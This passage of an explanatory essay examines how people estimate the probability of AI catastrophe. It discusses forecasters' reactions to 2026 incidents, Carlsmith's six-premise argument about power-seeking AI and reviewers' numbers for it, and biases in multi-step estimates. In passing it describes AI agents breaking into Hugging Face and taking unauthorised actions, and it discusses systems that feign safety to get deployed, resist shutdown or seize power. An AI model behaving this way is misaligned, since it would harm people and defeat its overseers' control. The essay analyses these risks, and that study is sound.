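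Alexander also criticises the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he reads as taking comfort from how little harm the incident did. He compares this to deciding that a hurricane isn't dangerous because its outer edge brings only light rain. Severe and mild dangers can both start with a small incident, so the small size of this one is only weak evidence of which kind AI is. The comparison works less well against people who had expected AI to go straight from harmless to catastrophic, since they had reason to think a small incident improbable.

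Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised his view because of an open letter. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Kokotajlo thought the letter made the better plans for managing advanced AI more likely. Alexander estimated that this raised Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of human survival by a single-digit number of percentage points.

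*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reports a much larger revision, up from 3.38% a year earlier. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The incidents affected the new estimate in both directions. AI systems had done things they admitted were wrong, which weakened the writer's hope that intelligence brings moral goodness. But people had also taken notice, which made the writer more optimistic that humans could stop a misaligned system. Together with other changes, this raised the estimate based on the writer's own reasoning from 37.5% to 42.2%.

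Most of the rise to 17.42% came from a new method of allowing for other people's views. The writer had previously cut the estimate by more than a factor of ten, using several "Bayes factors". The new version gives 60% of the weight to a median superforecaster estimate of 0.88%:

0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 = 17.42.

The same formula gives 15.5% when applied to the previous year's 37.5%, so about 12 of the 14 points of increase come from the change in method and only about 2 from a year of new evidence. The writer calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. The 0.88% is also a forecast of a different event, one that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

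*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes its writer becoming more worried about AI risk, but gives no new probability. The writer works for an organisation focused on AI safety and previously had a p(doom) of 5% to 15%, which they say was based on emotion. In 2022 they found an essay by Yudkowsky intellectually convincing but not quite real, and they later grew unimpressed by the view that humanity is doomed. They now say they were wrong to dismiss the more extreme fears, and that the vividness of the Hugging Face incident changed their mind. They expect a serious loss of control by default unless society responds, though they think it more likely than not that this outcome will be avoided.

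The strength of government responses is easier to forecast than extinction. In July 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act an 18% chance of passing the US House of Representatives before January 2027. They gave a 2.6% chance that, by the end of 2027, OpenAI or its staff would face formal enforcement action over the attack. These forecasts are some evidence against a quick legal correction, but companies could change their practices even if neither happens.

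### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found large disagreements between experts and generalist forecasters. The institute then tested whether discussion would bring people's views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the test, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and a journal version of the paper appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

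The study had 22 participants, 11 in each group. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI risk. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
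|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of about 1.2, and the concerned group's fell by a quarter. A sceptic at 0.12% would still need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%. Many participants also said the project's arguments were not why they changed their estimates. The gap is large partly because the researchers chose people who strongly disagreed.

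The participants looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. For each question, the researchers could compare a person's present estimate with the estimate that person would give after learning each answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a page of data and code for the study, gives an invented example of a forecaster called Eve, whose estimate is 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but her estimate would stay at 3% if that happened, so the question has no value to her.

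One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said a real demonstration would raise their estimates of the risk. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. The sceptics' strongest questions were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI, while the concerned group's were about alignment research. Near-term economic effects, a common topic in public debate, did not divide the groups much.

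Resolving one of the top questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. People can expect a gap to close even though each person's expected posterior equals their prior, because they can expect others to move. Suppose a concerned person at 20% gives a demonstration of dangerous capabilities a 60% chance, and would go to 26% if it happens and 11% if it doesn't. A sceptic who gives the demonstration only a 20% chance should expect that person's estimate to average 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 11% = 14%.

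*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, under which rational Bayesians must hold the same posterior if they have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's posteriors and rationality. The two sides in this disagreement probably didn't have identical priors, because they started from different reference classes. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others to extinction.

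The groups were much closer on other questions. Both saw about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including major declines in population or well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about timing.

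Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

A much shorter discussion changed some people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

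About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed where they were.

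People new to the subject changed their estimates most. The mean rise was 12 points among those who had heard a little about the arguments before, and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This is roughly what Bayesian updating would produce, because the arguments were new information mainly to newcomers. But newcomers may also have been more willing to give the answer the speaker seemed to want.

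The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so it was not representative of the public. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in a 2023 survey, though the survey question did not assume unimpeded development. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two researchers who reported the results.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in estimates, favouring the hypothesis that the event tended to push answers upwards over the hypothesis that rises and falls were equally likely. This is strong evidence that the audience changed its answers, but not that AI is dangerous.

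The rise also doesn't show that the audience reasoned badly. An ideal Bayesian would already have worked out every conclusion that follows from what they know, but real people haven't, so a good argument can justifiably change their estimates. If talks like this one always raise estimates, though, people who know that should raise theirs before they arrive or discount what they hear.

### Calculation or judgement

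None of these accounts of the 2026 incidents gives the two probabilities needed for a likelihood ratio. Their writers changed individual steps, adjusted weights or described a feeling. Participants in the adversarial collaboration came closer to the formal method because they considered in advance what they would believe given each possible answer.

Another sign of informal updating is that people tend to change their estimates rarely and in large jumps. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa calculates how many small changes it might take to move an estimate from 50% to either 0% or 100%. The full move has a variance of 0.5² = 0.25, while a one-point step has a variance of 0.01² = 0.0001. If the estimate moves only in one-point steps, it takes 2,500 of them on average, or nearly five a week for ten years.

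A commenter named Lawrence replied that the result depends on when evidence arrives. If people could learn nothing until the catastrophe happened or ten years had passed, the estimate would drift by about a tenth of a point a week. The two agreed that superforecasters make many small updates, and that making them larger and less frequent worsens near-term forecasts. They thought people make larger jumps partly because of emotion and partly because they only occasionally stop to think of a new number.

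Writing down likelihood ratios would still require judgement. To treat the superforecasters' 0.88% as evidence, for example, someone must estimate how probable such a low forecast would be if a catastrophe is coming. The ratio is close to 1 if superforecasters would miss the danger anyway, in which case their forecast should barely matter, but far below 1 if they would usually see it. Their record on short-range questions does not settle whether they would see it.

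*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that most of the benefit of explicit Bayesian reasoning comes from understanding the hypotheses rather than from the final number. Two people who worked through the warning-shot example might find that they agree on how hard alignment is and disagree only about whether governments and companies would respond. They could then look at how governments and companies responded to earlier failures.

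## Splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying

In his report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith separates the steps in this way on a larger scale. He divides one route to catastrophe into six claims, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get about 5% by 2070. He published the report in April 2021 as part of a research project at Open Philanthropy, though the numbers were his own and not the organisation's. They are now out of date, because he raised the total a year later and AI has changed a great deal since. But he gave a reason for every number, and twelve reviewers then gave their own numbers for his argument, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

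### The systems and the harm

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that gain power over people in ways nobody intended, because of problems with the systems' objectives. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI against each other. He defines power as whatever helps many different agents pursue many goals, such as money, computing power or control of infrastructure. Unlike a leaking nuclear plant, a power-seeking system would work against anyone who tried to stop it.

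The argument covers only "APS" (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It must also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power, such as what would happen if people tried to switch the system off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, makes plans but isn't strategically aware, because it models only the board. A program that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own.

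This is a lower bar than AGI, because an APS system need not be good at everything. Carlsmith says he deliberately included some systems that might be too weak to threaten anyone. This makes the first step of his argument more probable and the later steps less probable, so his probabilities make sense only with his definitions.

### Six premises and their numbers

Every probability after the first is conditional on all the premises before it.

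| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
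| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) restates the premises as unconditional claims. The premises can be examined one at a time in this form, but their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. APS systems cannot do a trillion dollars of damage unless they exist, so the unconditional probability of premise 4 already allows for the chance that premise 1 is false. Multiplying it by the 65% for premise 1 would count that chance twice.

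For premise 1, Carlsmith relied on his own view of AI progress and on other people's forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's model, which uses the human brain as a benchmark and extrapolates trends in machine learning, gave a chance above 65% of "transformative" AI by 2070. In a 2017 survey, experts gave a chance of over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2066. They gave only a 3% or 10% chance of full automation of labour by the same year. Carlsmith thought these answers too inconsistent to deserve much weight, but he thought a probability below 10% for premise 1 would be oddly confident.

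Carlsmith gives premise 2 a probability of 80% because many of the tasks people want AI to do seem to need planning and an understanding of the wider world. The most efficient way to train a capable system might also produce a planner, even if buyers would prefer something simpler. Carlsmith counts this as an incentive to build planners, just as people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones if no other kind can be made efficiently. The remaining 20% mainly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the work instead.

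Premise 3 is hard to judge because it is a comparison. A safe system here is one that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually encounters. Carlsmith thinks such systems could be hard to build because developers select systems for how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But he also thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, that ordinary testing would expose many unsafe systems, and that 50 years is a long time to make progress. An unsafe system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but only if its objectives gave it a reason to seek deployment and nobody caught it. He gave the premise a probability of 40%.

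The trillion dollars in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives the premise 65% because, if unsafe systems are tempting and much easier to build than safe ones, he expects the less responsible companies and governments to use them and pressure the rest to follow. He goes no higher partly because he expects a good number of warning shots before any failure this large. The dangerous systems might also have limited abilities, and everyone involved would have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake.

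He gives premise 5 only 40% because losing a trillion dollars is very far from losing control of the world. A system trying to take over would have to get computing power, money and machinery while people were trying to stop it. Even if it outperformed the best individual experts, it might not outperform large institutions with AI systems of their own. On the other hand, this much damage would already have shown that the world's safeguards were poor.

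Carlsmith spends little time on premise 6. It would be false if the AI systems that took over created a good future, perhaps because highly intelligent minds converge on good objectives. He thinks that an objective being right is a bad reason to expect minds to converge on it, and he gives the premise a probability of 95%.

### How firm the 5% is

A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system too limited to count as APS might seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, though he calls the adjustment unprincipled.

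The inputs are a much larger source of uncertainty. Carlsmith got about 0.1% when he used low-end values for the premises and about 40% when he used high-end values. Moderate inputs can produce this range, since six steps at 32% each multiply to about 0.1%, six at 61% to about 5%, and six at 86% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

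He also grouped the same argument into three premises, giving 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to deployed systems causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%. The 35% is lower than his earlier 40% because he no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. The two totals are close, but this is weak support for either, since he already had the six-premise version in mind and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

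Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the estimate more independently in the Alignment Newsletter. He put his own numbers into the argument without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided he had set premise 4 too low and raised his estimate to about 4%. He considered the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

When Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022, he gave no new numbers for the premises, but small increases would be enough to reach that total. If the first five premises rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and the last stayed at 95%, the product would be 10.4%. Few people could say with any confidence that 46% was a better estimate than 40% for premise 3.

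### Where the reviewers disagree

The twelve reviewers filled in a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which said some of the probabilities would concern "imprecisely operationalized claims". Their answers are public. The table below gives nine of them, with Carlsmith's numbers and the medians from a later panel of superforecasters. All figures are percentages.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
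|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
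| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | – | – | 95 | over 77 |

Soares used a three-step version, so the 95% he gave his last step covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. The overall figures did not have to equal the product of the premises' probabilities, and Kokotajlo's overall 65% is well above his product of 44%.

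The top and bottom totals in the table differ by a factor of more than three million, mostly because of two of Thorstad's answers. Carlsmith's total is about 233,000 times Thorstad's. Premise 3 accounts for a factor of 400, premise 5 for a factor of 80, and the other four premises together for a factor of only about 7. If Thorstad changed his answers on premises 3 and 5 to Carlsmith's 40% and kept the rest, his total would be 0.7%.

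Thorstad explains much of his doubt about premise 3 in his 2026 paper, which criticizes instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue it. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would care so little about anything else that they would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

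Thorstad thinks the known examples of faulty objectives fall far short of this. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys was put in an environment with plenty of keys, where it collected keys and ignored the chests. He says such examples often involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions and morality much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

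This is a good objection to treating premise 3 as obvious, but it is not enough to justify 0.1%. Weak arguments for a claim are a reason not to raise its probability, but starting so low requires a separate reason. A model's answer about an imaginary case is also limited evidence of how it will act, and in 2026 AI systems did things that their own output described as wrong. Those incidents fell far short of disempowering humanity, though, so they barely weaken Thorstad's point about scale.

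At the other extreme, Soares calls 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His three steps give 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%. He expects APS systems sooner than Carlsmith does, and he expects society to respond so incompetently that it would probably fail even if alignment were not especially hard. He also puts less hope in warning shots, because he thinks only a narrow range of systems would be capable enough to do enormous damage but still weak enough for people to correct.

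Two people's products can also be far apart even when neither gives an extreme answer. Kokotajlo gave a higher number than Garfinkel for every premise, by factors of 2.6, 1.1, 5, 1.8, 3.2 and 1.3, so his product was 108 times as high.

Some of the variation may come from reviewers reading the premises differently. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" seemed to have two meanings. Another anonymous reviewer, who is not in the table, put premise 6 below 0.1%, possibly because they misunderstood it.

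### What happens after the damage

The superforecasters reviewed the report for Good Judgment, a forecasting company, in a project that Open Philanthropy funded. They made their first forecasts alone, then discussed them as a group and gave their final numbers in May 2023.

The superforecasters' medians are higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises and lower for the last three. Multiplying their first four medians gives a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, fairly close to Carlsmith's 14%. But if that damage happens, Carlsmith gives a 38% chance that it grows into an existential catastrophe (0.40 × 0.95), while the superforecasters' medians imply 2% (0.05 × 0.40).

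Carlsmith notes that premise 6 is largely a question of ethics, and he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. But replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%. The main disagreement is over premise 5, whether people would regain control after a very expensive failure.

The estimates depend on definitions too. The same superforecasters gave an 80% probability to APS systems by 2070 but only 40% to AGI by then. Both numbers can be right because the definition of APS is less demanding, although Carlsmith was unsure whether the difference in definitions justified such a large gap.

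### Granting the first two premises

Premise 1 looks much more probable in 2026 than it did in 2021. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collect forecasts of when AI will be able to do every economically valuable task better than people. The dates range from 2027 to 2047, and the median forecast on the website Metaculus was 2032 as of April 2026. In 2021 Carlsmith quoted a Metaculus median of 2038 for the first AGI, though the two forecasts may define the milestone differently. APS systems don't need to be this capable, and all the dates fall at least two decades before 2070.

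The Hugging Face break-in is also relevant because hacking is one of the tasks on Carlsmith's list. It shows AI agents carrying out multi-step plans outside a laboratory exercise, though it does not show that they outperform the best human hackers. Premise 2 is also stronger now that companies compete to build such agents. Someone could still doubt it because narrower systems may be better value by the time APS systems are feasible.

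Suppose that both premises are true. The remaining four of Carlsmith's numbers then give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099,

or about 10%. The effect on other people's estimates depends on how much they had doubted the first two premises.

| | Product of all premises | First two granted |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Wallace (no number for premise 6) | 1.7% | 21% |
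| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Lifland | 30% | 51% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% |

None of these is a current estimate, even for someone who agreed with every number at the time. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 was an average over all the ways the first two premises might come true by 2070. As an invented example, suppose he thought APS systems were equally likely to arrive before or after 2045, and gave premise 3 a 55% chance in the early case and 25% in the late one, which average to 40%. Someone who learns that the systems are arriving early should use the 55%, and the product of the last four premises becomes 13.6%.

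The early arrival of APS systems raises the probability of the later premises in some ways and lowers it in others. Researchers lose much of the half-century that Carlsmith hoped they would have to make progress on the problem in premise 3, and there are more years before 2070 in which something can go wrong. But he expected automated factories, laboratories and weapons to be much easier for an AI system to control than equipment that needs human workers. If APS systems arrive before most of that automation, premise 5 becomes less probable.

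The probabilities also depend on the kind of AI. Carlsmith was writing about future systems in general, but by 2026 people could study large language models and the agents built on them. Thorstad's argument about these models' moral understanding supports a lower probability for premise 3, while the unauthorised actions of 2026 support a higher one. The probabilities for premises 4 and 5 depend heavily on how companies and governments respond, as in the earlier warning-shot example.

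Two people can therefore accept the first two premises, read about the same incidents and still reach very different estimates. Both might raise premise 3 to 60% and put premise 6 at 95%. If one expects effective reforms and puts premises 4 and 5 at 45% and 30%, the product is 7.7%. If the other expects little reform and puts them at 80% and 50%, it is 23%.

### Agreement that disappears

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer in the first table both gave an overall risk of 2%, but Wallace put premise 1 at 10% and premise 4 at 95%, while the anonymous reviewer put them at 90% and 10%. Direct estimates alone would not have shown this disagreement.

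Wallace and the anonymous reviewer should therefore react very differently to the same news. If both learned that APS systems had become feasible, and changed nothing else, Wallace's product would rise from 1.7% to 17%, while the anonymous reviewer's would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Evidence about whether such systems cause very costly failures would matter much more to the anonymous reviewer, because most of the possible increase in that reviewer's product would come from that step.

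Identifying the disputed premise doesn't settle its probability. Estimates for premise 1 can at least draw on trends in computing power and AI performance. For premises 3 to 5, the reviewers had to judge how future systems would behave and how people would respond, and part of premise 6 depends on what makes a future good. Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's probabilities for premise 3 differ by a factor of 750. Choosing between them requires evidence about how AI systems acquire their objectives, and multiplying probabilities doesn't provide that evidence.

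## Why multiplied estimates can come out too low or too high

Kokotajlo and Soares, the two most pessimistic reviewers of Carlsmith's report, objected to his method as well as his numbers. They worried that a list of six premises would push almost anyone's estimate down. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The term covers several mistakes that make multi-step estimates too low, but other mistakes make them too high.

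### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver, the founder of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, divided Trump's path to the nomination into six stages. He assumed a 50% chance of surviving each one, according to a passage reprinted in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). The product is 0.5⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%, which Silver gave as 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

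Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, but Silver decided that it was. In *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, Grindley quotes him as saying that he and his staff "made a big mistake". A MetaFilter thread, *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), quotes his view that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. With six equal stages, raising the chance of surviving each one from 50% to about 68% or 73% would have produced those figures.

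Silver's main reason for doubting Trump applied to every stage. He thought the Republican Party would go to great lengths to avoid nominating someone it saw as unreliable and unelectable. Trump would probably fail at some stage if this theory was right, but he might pass every stage if it was wrong. If he was still winning in the spring of 2016, that would be evidence against the theory, so his chance of surviving the remaining stages should have been well above 50%.

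### How the product gets too low

The blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's account of the fallacy in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a reply on his website, jefftk. Yudkowsky's first concern is that people fail to condition each step on the earlier ones. They may know the rule and still judge a late step using the beliefs they hold today. He suspects Silver pictured Trump collecting delegates in the world of August 2015, when he should have pictured a world in which Trump had already won several contests. Yudkowsky adds that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

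People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 1. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%. For the product to be 90%, the steps would have to average about 99%, and few people would be comfortable giving that estimate ten times. A sceptic can therefore get a low answer by listing more steps, even if somebody else supplies the probabilities.

Finally, the outcome may not need every step on the list. If there is another way to reach it, the product gives the probability of only one route. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's forecast, but says he has often seen it elsewhere.

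Yudkowsky (2017) rejects the method entirely in *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue he largely wrote in 2014. He says that people who multiply four or more informal probabilities have in effect decided to answer "no" to most questions before looking at them. He would not adjust the numbers upwards to compensate, because he doubts that this would produce good estimates either. He does think it can be wise to list the ways a project might fail and plan for each. None of this conflicts with "shut up and multiply", which is about multiplying a probability by a value.

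### A hidden common cause

Failing to condition is easiest to see when one unknown fact affects every step. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail. Each has a 90% chance of failing if the underlying problem is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy, and the two are equally likely. Once we know whether the problem is hard or easy, the failures are independent.

Taken alone, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). Someone who treats the three as independent gets 0.5³ = 12.5%. The correct calculation handles the hard and easy cases separately:

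0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 36.5%.

Multiplying the steps gives the same answer if each probability takes the earlier failures into account. The first failure is strong evidence that the problem is hard, so a second failure becomes much more likely.

| Safeguard | Chance of failing, ignoring the others | Chance of failing, given the earlier failures | Credence that the problem is hard after this failure |
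|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Second | 50% | 82% | 98.8% |
| Third | 50% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Product | 12.5% | 36.5% | |

The error grows with the number of steps. With six safeguards of this kind, multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives 1.6%, the same figure as in Silver's forecast, but the true probability is 26.6%.

Ignoring earlier steps can also make a product too high. Carlsmith's fifth premise is that AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. Damage on that scale would alarm governments, so someone who judged the premise while picturing today's level of concern might give it too high a probability.

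*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that multi-step estimates are systematically low, mainly because people underestimate how closely the steps are connected. The writer thinks the missing routes matter less in Carlsmith's case. The writer also compared the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave to the six premises. For 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability too.

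The writer warns readers to put almost no trust in this result. The sample is tiny, and some reviewers may be gloomier than others about everything, which would produce the same pattern even if the steps were independent. The post's argument about disagreement is better. People often make these estimates because somebody else expects a disaster. If the first three steps go as that person predicted, that is evidence for their whole view of the subject, including the parts that bear on the fourth step. An investor who lost money betting against the market on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday should hesitate to do so again on Thursday, even if each bet involved a different company and a different reason.

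### Replies in favour of splitting

Kaufman had a personal reason to reply, because Yudkowsky had called his cryonics estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had listed what might go wrong to estimate the chance that someone frozen after death could later be revived.

Kaufman answers that his numbers were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For instance, he estimated the chance of the cryonics organisation going out of business only for cases in which society had not collapsed first. For later steps, he also tried to imagine what else would be true by the time they mattered. He gave a low probability to simulating a revived person being too expensive, because a world that had got that far would very likely have cheap, powerful computers. He accepts that imagining such conditions is hard, and that this difficulty is a reason to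 take such predictions less seriously.

He also thinks the only serious route to revival was scanning the brain and running a simulation of it. He put physical revival below 0.1% because the chemicals used to protect the tissue are so toxic. He admits that he first made a version of the mistake of avoiding extreme probabilities. His original list had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which alone divided the final answer by four. He had fixed this in the version Yudkowsky attacked.

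Kaufman wanted cryonics to work, and before he began he had set a threshold above which he would sign up. This is some protection against choosing the steps to suit the answer. He also points out that two bad forecasts don't show how the method usually performs. Businesses often estimate how many website visitors will become customers by estimating the share who pass each stage. In his experience this works much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gives no figures. The comparison is limited because a business can count how many people reached each stage last month, and there are no past revivals or AI takeovers to count.

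Carlsmith gives a different reply, that an argument with fewer premises can hide real conjunctions. The last premise in his three-premise version is that deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe. For this to happen, the systems must seek power, do enormous damage and escape correction, and the result must be permanently bad. Because the premise is one short sentence, a reader may forget these conditions and give it too high a probability.

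### Experiments with lists and stories

Psychologists have found support for both worries. For *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When they divided natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers added up to 73%. Describing the same event in more detail, or "unpacking" it, had made it seem more probable.

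This matters for cryonics because Kaufman's list unpacks failure. Each named problem reminds people of a way to fail, so the list may lower their estimate of the chance of success even if it contains nothing they didn't already know. Kaufman reports that Yudkowsky still regarded the corrected version as an unpacking trick. Kaufman's remedy is to check estimates for consistency. Someone who gives a 50% chance of war, a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China has made a mistake unless they think the two wars could only happen together.

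The conjunction fallacy can make estimates too high. People commit it when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda as bright, outspoken and, as a student, deeply concerned with social justice. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In one version, 85% chose the second.

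Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave people a reason to expect the suspension, so the longer story seemed more believable.

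Detailed accounts of an AI takeover could have the same effect. Multiplying conditional probabilities prevents this particular mistake, because the product is never larger than any of its factors. But these experiments used questions that people answered quickly and without much knowledge, so they don't show how large either effect would be for someone who has studied a risk for months.

### Adding up routes

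A sum can mislead as badly as a product. Suppose the three failures in the earlier example are now separate routes to catastrophe, so that any one of them is enough. Each still has a 90% chance if the problem is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. The routes have a 50% chance each, and adding them gives 150%, which is obviously wrong. Treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, which looks like a respectable answer but is also too high. The true figure is

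1 − (0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³) = 63.5%.

The routes to catastrophe overlap, because when one of them leads to catastrophe, the problem is usually hard enough that the others do too. A total that ignores this hidden shared cause is too high, just as the product that ignored it was too low. The mistake is harder to notice when someone says there are many ways for things to go wrong but gives no numbers.

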